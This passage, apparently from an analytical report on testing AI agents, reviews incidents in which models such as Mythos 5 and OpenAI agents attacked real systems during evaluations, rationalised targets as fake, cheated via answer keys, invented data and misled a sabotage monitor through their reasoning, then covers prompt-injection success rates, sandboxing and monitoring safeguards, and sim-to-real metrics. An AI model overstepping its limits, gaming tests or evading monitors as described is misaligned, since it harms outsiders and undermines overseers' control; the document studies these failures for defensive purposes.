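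That result seems to conflict with AISI's finding that Mythos 5 sometimes attacked even after being explicitly told not to. The position of the information may explain the difference. When Anthropic's researchers reminded the model which systems it could touch, it stopped in 90% of replays if the reminder was the last thing it read, but in only 40% if it had taken three turns since reading it. AISI's instruction was in a long summary of work that the model had already begun.

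Even an honest belief that the environment was probably fake would not have justified the attack. Mythos 5 once put the chance that its target was real at 5%. An agent that goes ahead only when the expected benefit exceeds the expected harm should accept that risk only if attacking a real target would be less than 20 times as bad as missing the flag. When a researcher asked why it was proceeding despite the risk, the model lowered its estimate to between 1% and 2%. In 56% of such exchanges, it fell back on saying there was no risk, and in 7% it stopped or limited its actions.

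None of this shows that the model knowingly deceived itself or anyone else. Anthropic used tools that translate a model's internal activity into words to examine 234 actions where Mythos 5 described its environment as simulated. For 19% of these actions, the tools' output included signs that the environment was real. The tools can produce false statements, and Anthropic considers the result inconclusive.

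The biased reasoning also misled an automated monitor that Anthropic uses to detect sabotage and recklessness. The monitor flagged about half of Mythos 5's actions when it couldn't read the model's reasoning, but only about 1% when it could, because the reasoning led it to conclude that nothing was real.

### The attack on Hugging Face

OpenAI's agents reached real systems without this confusion about what they were doing. According to *OpenAI-HuggingFace*, they showed evaluation awareness during the incident by correctly recognising that they were in ExploitGym, a well-known public test.

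The attack began with tasks that the agents couldn't complete, for example because the tasks needed internet data that the agents couldn't access directly. Agents tried to get around the restriction and left files on a shared system. Other agents noticed the files and asked for help, and some replied with methods that worked. Agents then used these methods to leave OpenAI's systems and reach the test's answers on Hugging Face's servers. An agent could take all of these steps without thinking that Hugging Face was fake. Some agents kept probing the company after they had the answers, possibly to learn how the scoring worked.

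*OpenAI-HuggingFace* reproduced each step in a simulation with publicly available models. In one task, GLM 5.2 had to fill in missing blood-test results from files it couldn't reach. It tried to get past the network restrictions in all 64 runs and expressed reservations about hacking in only two. Yet in 47 runs it expressed concern that making up the results would be wrong. In another part, agents that had taken an answer key rarely raised ethical objections while they worked, but admitted afterwards that they had cheated. AISI found a similar difference between what Mythos 5 did during a task and what it said when asked.

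Teaching agents to recognise real systems would therefore not be enough to prevent such attacks, because an agent can recognise that a system is real and still attack it for a higher score, regardless of who owns it.

The reproduction also suggests how disbelief could spread between agents. On rare occasions, GLM 5.3 became suspicious and correctly warned other agents that parts of the environment seemed simulated. But if an agent posted the same warning about a live system, others might act on it without checking.

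### Disbelief in ordinary use

Models can easily get the date wrong because they learn about the world from text written before their release, so the true date can look like the future. Mythos 5 cited the year 2026 as evidence of a fake in 12% of its answers about AISI's developer, although Anthropic had released the model in June 2026. In one of Anthropic's later simulated tests, a model reasoned that a date in August 2026 must be false because the year was really 2025.

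Both examples come from security exercises, and there is much less evidence from everyday work. Järviniemi and colleagues cite an OpenAI finding of simulation awareness at a rate of 0.76% in internal use of its models. Models therefore sometimes raise the idea that they are in a simulation while doing real work, but the figure doesn't measure how often this idea changes what they do.

A wrong belief about the date would do little harm in a conversation, but in the shop described earlier it could lead an agent to dismiss a genuine complaint as a test message, or reject a valid invoice because its date seemed to be in the future. These examples are hypothetical.

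Anthropic thinks that behaviour like that in its incidents is unlikely in ordinary use, because users don't normally tell Claude to carry out a cyberattack and the released models have filters. Those are good reasons to expect fewer attacks, but Anthropic also tested its models on simulated software engineering, data and system maintenance tasks that they could complete only by testing or crossing the limits of their environment. Mythos 5 tried to cross those limits in 59% of runs, and the newer Mythos 5.1 in none. Because the tasks were designed this way, the rates are a poor estimate of everyday behaviour, but they suggest that Mythos 5's recklessness wasn't confined to hacking exercises.

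### Faulty set-up or faulty alignment

Anthropic at first blamed the incidents mostly on the set-up, calling them in July "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". The prompt had given Claude false information and an instruction to attack, and security exercises often contain realistic details. On this view, the models were arguably reasonable to treat whatever they found as part of the exercise.

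By September, Anthropic had changed its mind and attributed the incidents to two faults in the models: biased reasoning and a willingness to cause harm in pursuit of a narrow task. It also said it should not have made such strong claims about what Claude believed based only on what Claude had said. The company still thinks proper isolation from the internet would have prevented the incidents.

Järviniemi and colleagues reach a similar view of Mythos 5's alignment. They also stress that testers have to build environments in which a model can't cause harm even if it tries. Irregular has not given a competing explanation in its comments to the press. At the time of the July disclosure, a spokesperson for Irregular told Axios that the company's own investigation was still under way (*Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing*, 2026).

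The replays support both explanations. Behaviour often changed when Anthropic kept the same model but changed the set-up. For example, researchers gave the internal research model a command, not available in the real run, for ending an impossible task without penalty. In every replay with this command, the model gave up within four turns of discovering that its target had gone.

Different models also behaved differently in the same situation. In replays from the point where Mythos 5 committed to publishing its package, Mythos 5 held back on the next turn about 23% of the time, while Opus 5 always did. But Opus 5 almost never held back when it was placed in the research model's run just before the attack on neighbouring systems. Replays in which a model continues another model's work may not show how it would have behaved from the start.

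I think the set-up explains why the agents could reach real victims, and alignment explains much of what they did after seeing evidence that the victims were real. Alignment matters more outside a laboratory because, while a tester can disconnect an exercise from the internet, an agent that handles email or payments needs its connections, and its instructions will rarely list every system it must leave alone.

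So far, the detailed evidence on Anthropic's incidents comes from Anthropic. Its September conclusions are less flattering to the company than its July ones, which makes them somewhat more credible, but they still need independent checking. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, has agreed to investigate all four incidents, with access to the records and to staff, but it doesn't appear to have published its findings by early November 2026. It published a report on Anthropic that month, but The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* describes that report as separate from METR's work on the incidents.

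### Whether training in simulations is to blame

Developers train agents largely in simulations, so an agent might learn that apparent people and systems are usually fake. Järviniemi and colleagues suggest that training may also have rewarded a more general habit of accepting whatever conclusion helps complete the task, whether or not the evidence supports it. A model with this habit would call its target simulated when that removed an obstacle. They present this as a hypothesis because they had no detailed information about how Anthropic trained Mythos 5.

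Anthropic found no single cause for this behaviour. It searched its training records for episodes in which a model recognised a constraint and then argued its way around it. For Mythos 5, the share of episodes with such reasoning fell from 3.4% early in training to 2.0% late in training, which counts against the idea that training steadily rewarded it. Arguments that something wasn't real made up 0.5% of the flagged episodes, or roughly one in 10,000 of all episodes. In one of them, the model entered a made-up card security number, reasoning that it was in a simulated environment.

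Those figures don't rule out a link with simulations. In training, a model that treats its surroundings as fake is usually right, so the habit may do no visible harm until the model deals with real people or systems. A search for biased reasoning could easily miss a belief that was correct at the time. The model might also have learned the habit without stating it in its written reasoning.

Stronger evidence shows that flawed training can make agents cross boundaries. Anthropic trained a version of Opus 4.8 in environments that encouraged it to cheat for a higher score. In a simplified simulation of the Hugging Face incident, this version carried out the attack in 38% of runs, while none of eight production models ever did. Anthropic also found that more alignment training reduced biased reasoning on a separate test.

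Neither experiment measured whether exposure to simulations makes an agent disbelieve real input. A developer could test this by training two copies of a model on the same tasks, giving one more input from live systems, and comparing how each responds to evidence that its surroundings are real. Neither Anthropic nor AISI reports such a comparison, so the link between training in simulations and this error is still only suspected.

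## Risks of live channels and ways to limit them

Since the July 2026 incidents, Anthropic and AISI have changed how they run tests, mainly to limit what agents can do to outsiders. But a live channel also lets outsiders influence the agent through the emails, web pages and files it reads.

### Why agents obey text they should only read

Prompt injection occurs when a third party places text in an agent's input and the agent treats it as instructions. The text might be in a web page, a product review or a comment in a program's code. For example, a supplier's email could contain an instruction, perhaps invisible to a human reader, for the shop agent to send its next payment to a different account.

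A model can't reliably reject such text because its instructions and its data arrive in the same form. The harness joins the developer's instructions, the user's request and every tool result into one sequence, and the model writes its next words based on all of it. Markers show where each part begins, and developers train models to give priority to the developer and the user. But this priority is a tendency learned from examples, which the software doesn't enforce. By contrast, a program can pass a customer's name to a conventional database in a separate slot that the database never runs as a command.

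Perfect labels wouldn't solve the problem either, because agents often have to act on requests in their data. A shop agent should follow a supplier's request to use a new order form, but not a request to use a new bank account, at least until someone has checked it. Both requests arrive in the same kind of email, so the agent has to judge what the shop's owner would want. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) argues that prompt injection can't be prevented in general, although developers are getting much better at blocking it in specific cases.

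### How often injections succeed

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a competition in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts to hijack agents built on 13 models. The 41 scenarios covered agents that used tools, wrote code or operated a computer. In one, the attacker wrote a marketing email meant to make an inbox-sorting agent mark a message about an important deadline as read. In most scenarios, an attack counted only if the agent took the harmful action and its final reply gave the user no sign of it. Success rates ranged from 0.5% of attempts for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

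Unlike most real attackers, contestants could read the conversation up to the point of attack and knew exactly which action they had to cause. But they had only one turn per conversation, whereas a real sender could read the agent's reply and write again. The rates also average over skilled and unskilled contestants and leave out many harmful actions that the agent disclosed.

A low success rate per attempt gives limited protection against someone who can keep trying. According to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, very strong attacks in a benchmark from the security firm Gray Swan succeeded against the model 4.7% of the time on one attempt, 33.6% within ten and 63% within 100. The single-attempt rate is about nine times the model's rate in the competition, probably because the benchmark used only strong attacks.

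Newer models do better. Schneier on Security reports results on a later Gray Swan test from Anthropic's system card (a developer's safety report on a model) for Claude Opus 5. Attacks succeeded within 15 attempts 2.0% of the time against Opus 5, 16.5% against Muse Spark and 20.0% against GPT-5.6 Sol. A single attempt against Sol succeeded 3.1% of the time. If every attempt had the same independent chance, at least one of 15 attempts would succeed 38% of the time (1 − 0.969<sup>15</sup> ≈ 0.38). The actual rate was lower, which suggests that some scenarios were much easier to attack than others, so a low average can coexist with a serious weakness in one kind of task.

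In OpenAI's tests, attacks in outside content were harder to resist than attacks typed directly into the chat. GPT-5.6 Sol failed on about 0.05% of attacks in the chat but 3.77% of those in content it processed, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026). OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra failed on 0.21% of attacks in outside content. OpenAI used an automated attacker called GPT-Red both to train Astra and to test it, so an attacker with different methods might succeed more often.

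The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that no attack succeeded against Opus 5 in 129 browser scenarios when the model ran in Anthropic's own software. Even if those scenarios were a random sample of what the agent will meet, the true success rate of attacks could be as high as 2.3%, because at that rate there would be about a 5% chance of seeing no successful attacks in 129 scenarios (0.977<sup>129</sup> ≈ 0.05).

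All these tests measure how often an attack works once it reaches the agent, not how many real emails or web pages contain one. Suppose 20 hostile emails reach a shop's agent in a year, and each independently has the average chance of success from OpenAI's test. The chance that at least one succeeds would be 4% against Astra and 54% against Sol. The shop's owner doesn't know how many hostile emails will arrive, and the number may rise once criminals learn that an agent reads the inbox.

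### False, private and recycled information

An outdated price list or a supplier's honest mistake can mislead an agent. A filter that looks for hidden instructions will not catch these, because they contain none. Other agents can also supply false information. Tekofsky reports that in the AI Village, Gemini 2.5 Pro's claims that its software was broken led other agents to doubt their own computers.

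A real inbox also contains private information about people who never agreed to take part in a test, such as customers' addresses and complaints about staff. Anything the agent reads can end up in its logs or, if it can send messages, in an email to the wrong person. Private data also makes results harder to check. In July, Anthropic planned to publish only one lightly redacted transcript from its incidents, to protect the organisations its models had attacked. A tester can avoid much of this by giving the agent new, empty accounts, as Kapoor and colleagues did for their iPhone app.

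An agent can mistake its own earlier output for evidence. When OpenAI's o3 couldn't find real data in the AI Village, it habitually wrote plausible placeholders and then forgot that it had invented them. Email makes this mistake easy. A shop agent might guess in a message that cola costs 40 cents a can, and the supplier's reply might quote that message. If the agent later searches its inbox for the price, it will find "40 cents" in an email from the supplier, although the supplier never agreed to that price.

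The same thing can happen between runs. AISI's *Incident Report* describes an agent that left public messages on GitHub offering to work with other agents on the same challenge. The agent also left accounts and instructions for using them, which later agents found and used. Those later runs were therefore not independent tests, and resetting AISI's own machines would not have made them so.

### Costs to people outside the test

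Agents with an email account can easily bother strangers. Claude agents in the AI Village tried to send roughly 300 emails whose claims were mostly false. Only dozens arrived, because the other addresses didn't exist. When the organisers later asked the agents to do acts of kindness, the agents sent unsolicited thank-you emails, which some recipients considered spam. The organisers then told the agents not to send people unsolicited messages. During an earlier experiment that the agents ran on human volunteers, the organisers had also stepped in to stop the agents misleading participants about payment and ethics board approval.

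Tests can also take up the time of people who check submissions. Apple's reviewers had to assess the app that an agent wrote for Kapoor and colleagues. The researchers told Apple's product security team about the experiment after the review was over and four weeks before publishing the results. In AISI's incident, a maintainer of the open-source project had to examine and reject the agent's harmful code.

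An agent without a budget may try to spend someone else's money. In Anthropic's incident with the PyPI package, Mythos 5 needed a phone number to register an email address. According to Anthropic, it tried to pay for one by using login details for online payment processors and looking for cryptocurrency. Both attempts failed, and it found a free email provider instead.

Agents may also break the rules of the sites they use. GitHub confirmed that some of the actions in AISI's incident violated its terms of service, and Reddit suspended one of the AI Village's first agents for being a bot. A tester who opens accounts for an agent should therefore check whether the site allows automated use.

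Damage to outside systems is the hardest kind of harm to reverse. One of Anthropic's models scanned about 9,000 targets on the internet after losing contact with its own, and another deleted records at a real company. AISI counted 19 actions outside the limits of its test in 10 of 122 runs. It found no real-world harm from them but acknowledges that in several cases the outcome depended on people being alert, and that there was no technical barrier to stop a more capable agent.

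### Five ways to connect an agent

A tester can choose how much of the real world to let in and how much the agent may do to it:

| Arrangement | Unscripted events that survive | Remaining risk | What the tester can no longer measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded input replayed | those that occurred during the recording | private data in the recording; old injections, though with no way to act outside the test | responses to actions that nobody took at the time; new events |
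| Live input, no actions | new prices, news, faults and attacks | false information; injections; data leaking through page requests | how people and systems respond to the agent |
| Live input, last action intercepted | also errors and page changes on the way to the last step | earlier steps that reach the site; a final action that the interceptor misses | everything after the last step, such as a refusal or complaint |
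| Live actions after human approval | also replies to approved actions | mistakes by the approver; costs to outsiders from approved actions | what the agent would have caused without approval |
| Free live action | all that occur during the run | every risk above, up to the limits on access and spending | how another agent would have done in exactly the same situation |

A recording is the safest way to use real material, but it can't respond when the agent does something new, such as asking a supplier for a discount that the previous manager never requested. If an agent has a 5% chance of departing from the recorded choices at each step, it has about a 36% chance of staying within the recording for 20 steps (0.95<sup>20</sup> ≈ 0.36).

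An agent that can only read live input can still send information out, because it has to request each web page it reads. The address in that request can contain a private detail, so an injection could cause the agent to reveal it just by opening a link. Testers can reduce this risk by allowing only listed sites or by having separate software fetch the pages.

Intercepting the last action, as ClawBench does, works best where a single click commits the user. It works poorly for negotiation because every message affects a real person and no message is clearly the last.

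Human approval protects outsiders only if it covers the right actions. Kapoor and colleagues' agent needed approval to publish its app, but not to fill in the form where it entered a fake phone number. The approver also has to see the action itself, because Dziemian and colleagues' contestants hijacked an agent thousands of times without its final reply revealing the attack. In a shop, that means showing the approver the account number from the payment system instead of the agent's description of the payment. Approvers who see hundreds of routine requests will probably start approving them without reading them.

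A tester can observe the full consequences of unsupervised decisions, such as Claudius's discounts, only by letting the agent act freely in a live environment. Even then, the tester may not learn of harm to people who never complain.

### Checks before a channel opens

In its July report, Anthropic identified several precautions that could have prevented its incidents. In August it published rules for outside organisations that test its unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards. AISI drew similar lessons from its own incident. Anthropic's rules are for cybersecurity tests, but most of them apply to any agent with a live channel.

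The tester should first check every network path. Anthropic found that it had relied largely on one layer of defence, the configuration of the environment. It now requires cyber tests to run by default with no outside connection except to the model, and testers must verify this before every evaluation. The keys for that connection stay outside the environment, where the agent can't take them. AISI's cyber exercises previously allowed internet access by default, but staff must now justify it for each test.

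Anthropic also asks testers to have the model look for ways out of its sealed environment. The model first studies the configuration and then tries to escape, without internet access and under close supervision. It is told to stop and report if it succeeds. Ideally, a second sealed environment surrounds the first. The test is useful for finding weaknesses, but a failed attempt doesn't prove that no way out exists.

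Testers should also confirm that the agent can complete the task by permitted means, because agents that can't reach their target often look for another route. In some of AISI's runs, a faulty prompt led the agent to wrongly conclude that every solution lay outside the intended scope. The faulty prompt doesn't fully explain the incident, since some agents misbehaved even with the instructions they needed.

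The agent also needs a truthful account of what it may access. Anthropic's rules call for every prompt to list the targets, the permitted actions and the network limits, and to phrase these limits as instructions. If somebody has left a connection open, the instruction "You should not access the internet" still applies, but the statement "You do not have internet access" is false and gives the agent a reason to think real websites are fake. Explicit limits prevented most but not all of Astra's attacks in AISI's simulations, so testers can't rely on instructions alone.

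A person or program has to monitor the agent while it works. Rep. Casar's office in the US Congress pointed out in a letter to Anthropic that the earliest incident then known went undetected for about three months. Anthropic later found an incident from January that had gone unnoticed for about seven months, partly because the company's first search had missed a set of transcripts. AISI's agents misbehaved from 25 to 28 July before general security monitoring detected data leaving through Tor, a network that hides where traffic comes from. AISI then stopped every run within about an hour.

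Anthropic's new monitor checks for attempts to probe or escape the environment, and for unexpected internet access. It blocks such actions before they take effect, ends the task and alerts a person. Anthropic says its live monitors reliably catch the behaviour seen in its incidents, though new kinds of behaviour are harder to catch than known ones. A monitor should not depend too heavily on the agent's written reasoning. Mythos 5's reasoning misled one of Anthropic's monitors, and OpenAI reports that Astra is less likely than its predecessor to include incriminating information in its reasoning. A second monitor that receives only actions and network traffic would avoid this problem.

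Before the run starts, the tester also needs to write a rule for stopping it. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI's new tools alert its safety and security teams within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity, and pause the work automatically if staff can't resolve the alert in that time. An automatic pause is sensible because it works even when no staff are available. But half an hour is long enough for an agent to send many emails or publish harmful software, so irreversible actions need a block that works immediately. The agent should also have a way to end an impossible task itself.

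Finally, the tester should decide in advance whom to notify if something goes wrong. Anthropic identified its first three incidents on 24 July and contacted the affected organisations on 27 July, but by 30 July it had still not reached one of them. AISI worked with GitHub to remove what its agents had left behind and to notify the users those agents had contacted. A list of contacts at each site, supplier and payment company would save time, and the person responsible for using it should have authority to stop the test.

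### Stating limits without announcing a test

Truthful instructions about scope, such as a list of target machines and forbidden networks, can reveal that a test is under way. Kapoor and colleagues, who announced their test, think that hiding an evaluation from a leading model is increasingly futile, because models are getting better at detecting tests and a future agent could find the researchers' published plans. But testers can't announce a test if they want to know how an agent behaves when it thinks nobody is checking.

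Testers can often keep the purpose of a test private without saying anything false. Employers routinely tell staff which accounts they may use and whom they may contact, so giving an agent similar limits doesn't reveal that it is being tested. Phrasing the limits as instructions also helps when only part of the environment is real. If the tester tells an agent that its payments go to a dummy account, the agent may become careless with money. An instruction to stay within a budget and treat every person as real works whether or not the payments go through.

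However, testers who give an agent a full list of limits cannot see whether it would have respected them unprompted. AISI had not told its agents to avoid deceiving people, because it was not clear that models with alignment training needed to be told. That omission exposed a serious weakness, but it also adversely affected people who had not agreed to take part. Testers who want to measure this judgement can leave the limits out in a sealed simulation and accept that the agent may recognise it is being simulated, but on a live channel, protecting outsiders should come first.

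### A shop agent with a supplier inbox

Suppose an agent has run a shop with invented suppliers, and the owner now wants it to handle real supplier email. The owner could start by replaying three months of old messages with private details removed, and adding test messages that contain hidden instructions or altered bank details. This would show whether the agent matches invoices to orders and ignores the planted attacks, but not how suppliers would respond to the way it bargains.

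Before connecting the real inbox, the owner restricts the agent's machine so that it can connect only to the model and one new mailbox. The owner then tries, from that machine, to open a public website and to email an address that isn't on the list of suppliers. Both should fail. The payment password stays in separate software, so the agent can request a payment but can't reveal the password.

For the first two weeks, the agent reads live email and drafts replies without sending them. This lets the owner see how it handles late deliveries, unexpected price rises and any real fraud. The software also labels quoted text in each reply with the name of its original writer, so the agent doesn't mistake its own guess about the price of cola for the supplier's promise.

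The agent's instructions might allow it to write to 12 named suppliers and order up to $200 of stock a day, and forbid it to contact anyone else or pay any account that isn't on file. These instructions are all true and don't mention a test. The software enforces the same limits, because the agent might misread its instructions or follow an injected one. If the agent tries to exceed a limit, the software blocks the action and pauses the run until the owner has read the log.

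At first, the owner approves each message before the agent sends it. The owner also tells suppliers that an AI agent is writing to them and gives them the phone number of a person who can help if, for example, the agent orders 600 cans instead of 60. Suppliers who know they are dealing with an AI agent may behave differently, perhaps by testing what it will agree to, which would make the results a less accurate guide to how they would treat a human buyer.

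If the approved messages cause no problems, the owner can let the agent place small repeat orders on its own. Changes to bank details should still require a phone call to a number already on file. Suppliers rarely change banks, so this check takes little time, and it protects the shop from what could be the most expensive prompt injection it receives by email.

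## Measuring whether simulated results hold in the real world

A shop owner who has run an agent with simulated suppliers and then with real ones can check how well the first results predicted the second. The owner may want to know whether the simulated success rate was accurate, whether the simulation ranked competing agents correctly, or whether agents failed for the same reasons in both settings. A simulation can get any one of these right and the others wrong.

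### Scores, rankings and failures

The table gives invented success rates for four agents that handle customer requests in a real shop and in three simulations of it. The last three rows compare each simulation with the real shop, using measures defined in the next part.

| | Real shop | Simulation X | Simulation Y | Simulation Z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 70% | 90% | 65% | 70% |
| Agent B | 60% | 80% | 56% | 60% |
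| Agent C | 55% | 75% | 60% | 40% |
| Agent D | 35% | 55% | 39% | 50% |
| Average | 55% | 75% | 55% | 55% |
| Pearson correlation | | 1.00 | 0.95 | 0.61 |
| Spearman correlation | | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Mean maximum rank violation | | 0 | 0.025 | 0.10 |

Simulation X overstates every agent's success rate by 20 points but ranks all four correctly. The owner could use it to choose an agent, but not to predict how many customers would get what they asked for. Simulation Z gets the average right and matches the real success rates of A and B exactly, but it ranks D above C. An owner who used it to choose between C and D would pick D, whose real success rate is 20 points lower.

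A simulation can reproduce agents' real-world scores and ranking even when the agents fail for different reasons. Suppose agent B fails 40% of requests in both settings, but it misreads delivery dates in the simulation and gives in to people who want discounts in the real shop. A developer who corrected the misread dates would raise only the simulated score. If simulated customers instead demanded a discount in every conversation, they would expose the weakness that matters in the real shop, but all four agents might fail nearly every time, making the scores and the ranking useless.

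To compare failures, testers have to read runs from both settings and sort the failures by cause. Successful runs can also differ. In *X2Real* (2026), a robot benchmark, one robot put a spoon into a bowl in 100% of real attempts and 80% of simulated ones, but it did so differently in the two settings.

### Correlation and rank violation

Robotics researchers have worked on this problem the longest. They usually report Pearson's correlation, which is 1 when the simulated and real scores lie on a rising straight line and about 0 when they have no linear relationship. If agent *i* scores *x<sub>i</sub>* in simulation and *y<sub>i</sub>* in reality, and *x̄* and *ȳ* are the averages over all agents, then

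*r* = Σ(*x<sub>i</sub>* − *x̄*)(*y<sub>i</sub>* − *ȳ*) / √(Σ(*x<sub>i</sub>* − *x̄*)² × Σ(*y<sub>i</sub>* − *ȳ*)²).

In simulation Z, the four agents differ from the average by 15, 5, −15 and −5 points. In the real shop, they differ from the average by 15, 5, 0 and −20. The products of these pairs add up to 350, and the squares add up to 500 for the simulation and 650 for the shop, so *r* = 350 / √(500 × 650) = 0.61.

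*Evaluating Real-World Robot Manipulation Policies in Simulation* (Li, Hsu et al., 2024) identifies two weaknesses in Pearson's correlation. The correlation is lower when simulated scores don't rise in a straight line with real ones, even if the simulation ranks the agents correctly. It is also unstable when the agents perform similarly. If the four real success rates were between 54% and 56%, luck in a few runs could change the correlation greatly.

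Spearman's correlation uses only the order of the agents, so it solves the first problem but doesn't measure how much each mistake matters. Simulations Y and Z each swap one pair of adjacent agents, so both score 0.80. But Y swaps B and C, which are 5 points apart in reality, while Z swaps C and D, which are 20 points apart.

Li and colleagues therefore proposed the mean maximum rank violation (MMRV) for SIMPLER, their set of simulated robot tasks. For each agent, the tester finds the other agents that the simulation ranks in the wrong order relative to it, and takes the largest real difference in performance between it and any of them. The MMRV is the average of these values over all agents, and lower is better. In simulation Z, the largest violation is 0.20 for C, 0.20 for D and zero for A and B, so the MMRV is 0.40 / 4 = 0.10. In simulation Y, it is (0.05 + 0.05) / 4 = 0.025.

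The MMRV doesn't reflect simulation X's 20-point error, because X ranks all the agents correctly. It can also be low just because the agents perform similarly. If all their real scores are within 2 points of one another, even a simulation that ranks them at random will have an MMRV of at most 0.02. A tester should therefore also report the range of real scores. *A Practical Recipe Towards Improving Sim-and-Real Correlation for VLA Evaluation* (2026) uses all three measures, because they capture different errors.

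None of these measures is very informative with only a few agents. By the usual approximation, a Pearson correlation of 0.95 across four agents is compatible with a true correlation anywhere from slightly below zero to nearly 1.

### What robotics researchers found

In *Sim2Real Predictivity*, Kadian, Truong and colleagues (2019) tested nine navigation programs on a small wheeled robot in a room with cardboard obstacles, and in simulation using a 3D scan of the same room. With the simulator settings from a 2019 competition, the correlation between simulated and real success was only 0.18. Nearly all the programs succeeded almost every time in simulation, but their real success rates varied widely.

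One cause was that the simulated robot slid along a wall when it hit one, while the real robot stopped. The programs had learned to use the sliding as a shortcut. After the researchers switched it off, the correlation rose to 0.844. On a score that also rewards short routes, the number of pairs ranked in the wrong order fell from 9 of 36 to 5. The real runs took 40.5 hours and the simulated ones took less than a minute, so a simulator this accurate would save a lot of work.

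However, the researchers tried 22 combinations of settings and reported the highest correlation, measured on the same nine programs. Some of the improvement may be luck, and with so few programs the true correlation could be as low as about 0.4. Still, much of the improvement is more likely to carry over to new programs because the sliding was a real fault in the simulator.

When Li and colleagues ranked six robot policies (programs that turn camera images into movements) on three kinds of task, SIMPLER did better still, with an average correlation of 0.924 and an average MMRV of 0.056. The usual shortcut, measuring how closely a policy predicts recorded human demonstrations, had a correlation of 0.308 and an MMRV of 0.375.

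Li and colleagues also found that adding realism to only part of a scene could make a simulation less useful. In their drawer tasks, the plain simulation had an MMRV of 0.087. Adding a photographic background and realistic drawers raised the MMRV to 0.142. It fell to 0.050 only when the robot arm matched too. Li and colleagues suspect that the mismatch between parts of the scene confused the policies.

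The researchers' best evidence is a prediction they tested on a real robot arm. In simulation, a policy called Octo-Base was unusually sensitive to the arm's appearance, so they wrapped the real arm in gift paper to see whether the same was true in reality. The wrapping affected Octo-Base more than a policy that had been less sensitive in simulation. A simulator that correctly predicts new results deserves more trust than one that only fits existing results.

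A high correlation between simulated and real results may not extend to new policies or tasks. *AutoEval* (2025) found that one policy did very poorly at putting a toy aubergine in a sink in SIMPLER but usually succeeded with the real robot. In *X2Real*, the correlation was 0.96 for general handling of objects but 0.74 over all tasks. *MolmoSpaces* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.96 with 752 real attempts at picking up objects, but it had fewer real attempts at opening and closing things, so its evidence on those tasks is weaker.

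In tests of language models, a high correlation can also hide large errors. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, OpenAI researchers used replayed conversations to forecast how often new models would misbehave in each of 20 ways. Across 60 forecasts, the correlation with the actual rates was 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. One of the behaviours was calculator hacking, in which the model uses its browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched the web. For GPT-5.4, the researchers forecast 1.7 cases per 100,000, but the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times the forecast.

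On average, the GPT-5.4 forecasts were also no better than assuming that every rate would stay the same as for the previous model. But they were better than that assumption in 8 of the 11 categories where the rate had changed by at least half. A correlation on a logarithmic scale can be high just because some kinds of misbehaviour are always far more common than others. Testers should therefore compare a simulation's results with the simplest available forecast as well as with real-world results.

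To find the source of the errors, the researchers had GPT-5.4 respond again to its own recorded conversations. Since the model and the users were the same, any difference had to come from the simulated environment. They concluded that their largest error would have been about 2.5-fold with a perfect environment.

### Correcting a simulated score with a few real runs

A tester who wants the right score, and has many simulated runs but only a few real ones, can combine them using prediction-powered inference. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, developed it for scientists who have many predictions from a machine-learning model and a few real measurements. The method needs some tasks that the agent has attempted both in simulation and in reality. The estimate is

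average simulated score + average of (real score − simulated score) on the paired tasks.

Suppose an agent passes 72% of 1,000 simulated tasks. The tester then draws 60 more tasks at random from the same source and runs each one in both settings:

| | Passed in reality | Failed in reality | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passed in simulation | 31 | 11 | 42 |
| Failed in simulation | 2 | 16 | 18 |
| Total | 33 | 27 | 60 |

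The agent passed nine fewer of the 60 tasks in the real world than in simulation, so the correction is −9/60, or −15 percentage points, and the estimated real-world pass rate is 72 − 15 = 57%.

The margin of error comes from the simulated score and from the difference between real and simulated scores on the paired tasks. The simulated score has a variance of 0.72 × 0.28 / 1,000 ≈ 0.0002. The difference is 1, 0 or −1 on each paired task, with a variance of 13/60 − 0.15² ≈ 0.194, which contributes 0.194 / 60 ≈ 0.0032. The standard error is the square root of the sum, about 0.059, so the 95% margin is 11 to 12 points. The 60 real runs alone give an estimate of 55%, with a margin of 13 points.

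In this case, the 1,000 simulated tasks reduced the uncertainty only about as much as 12 extra real tasks would have. Running a million simulated tasks would hardly reduce it further, because nearly all the uncertainty comes from the 13 paired tasks where the simulated and real results differed.

Now suppose that the results differed on only three of the 60 tasks, and that the agent passed all three only in simulation. The correction is −5 points and the estimate is 67%, with a margin of 6 points. A tester would need about 230 real runs to get the same precision without simulation.

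If the two settings disagree too often, adding simulated scores makes the estimate less precise than the real runs alone. With 17 disagreements instead of 13 and the same correction, the margin would be slightly more than 13 points. Angelopoulos (2023), in *PPI++*, describes a version of the method that avoids this by giving the simulation a weight, λ, and choosing it from the data:

average real score + λ × (average simulated score − simulated average on the paired tasks).

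The tester ignores the simulation when λ = 0 and uses the original method when λ = 1. For the 13 disagreements above, the best λ is about 0.6, which gives an estimate of 56% with a margin of about 10 points.

The correction can work with a poor simulator, but the tasks run in reality must be a fair sample. If the tester chooses the 60 easiest tasks, the correction will apply only to easy tasks. *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* (2026) adds that the predictions must be independent of the data used to correct them, so a tester shouldn't adjust the simulator to fit the 60 pairs and then reuse those pairs for the correction. A new agent needs its own pairs because it may exploit the simulator differently. The method also can't correct errors in judging the real runs. If a grader wrongly passes half-finished orders in both settings, the estimate will be too high.

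### A test of the method on robots

Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025) applied the method to robot arms in *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*. They wanted to know how well one policy, trained to pick up a tomato and put it on a plate, would do with other objects. They tested it on about 120 objects, mostly toy kitchen items, and made a 3D model of each from a photograph. They scored each attempt from 0 for no grasp to 1 for complete success.

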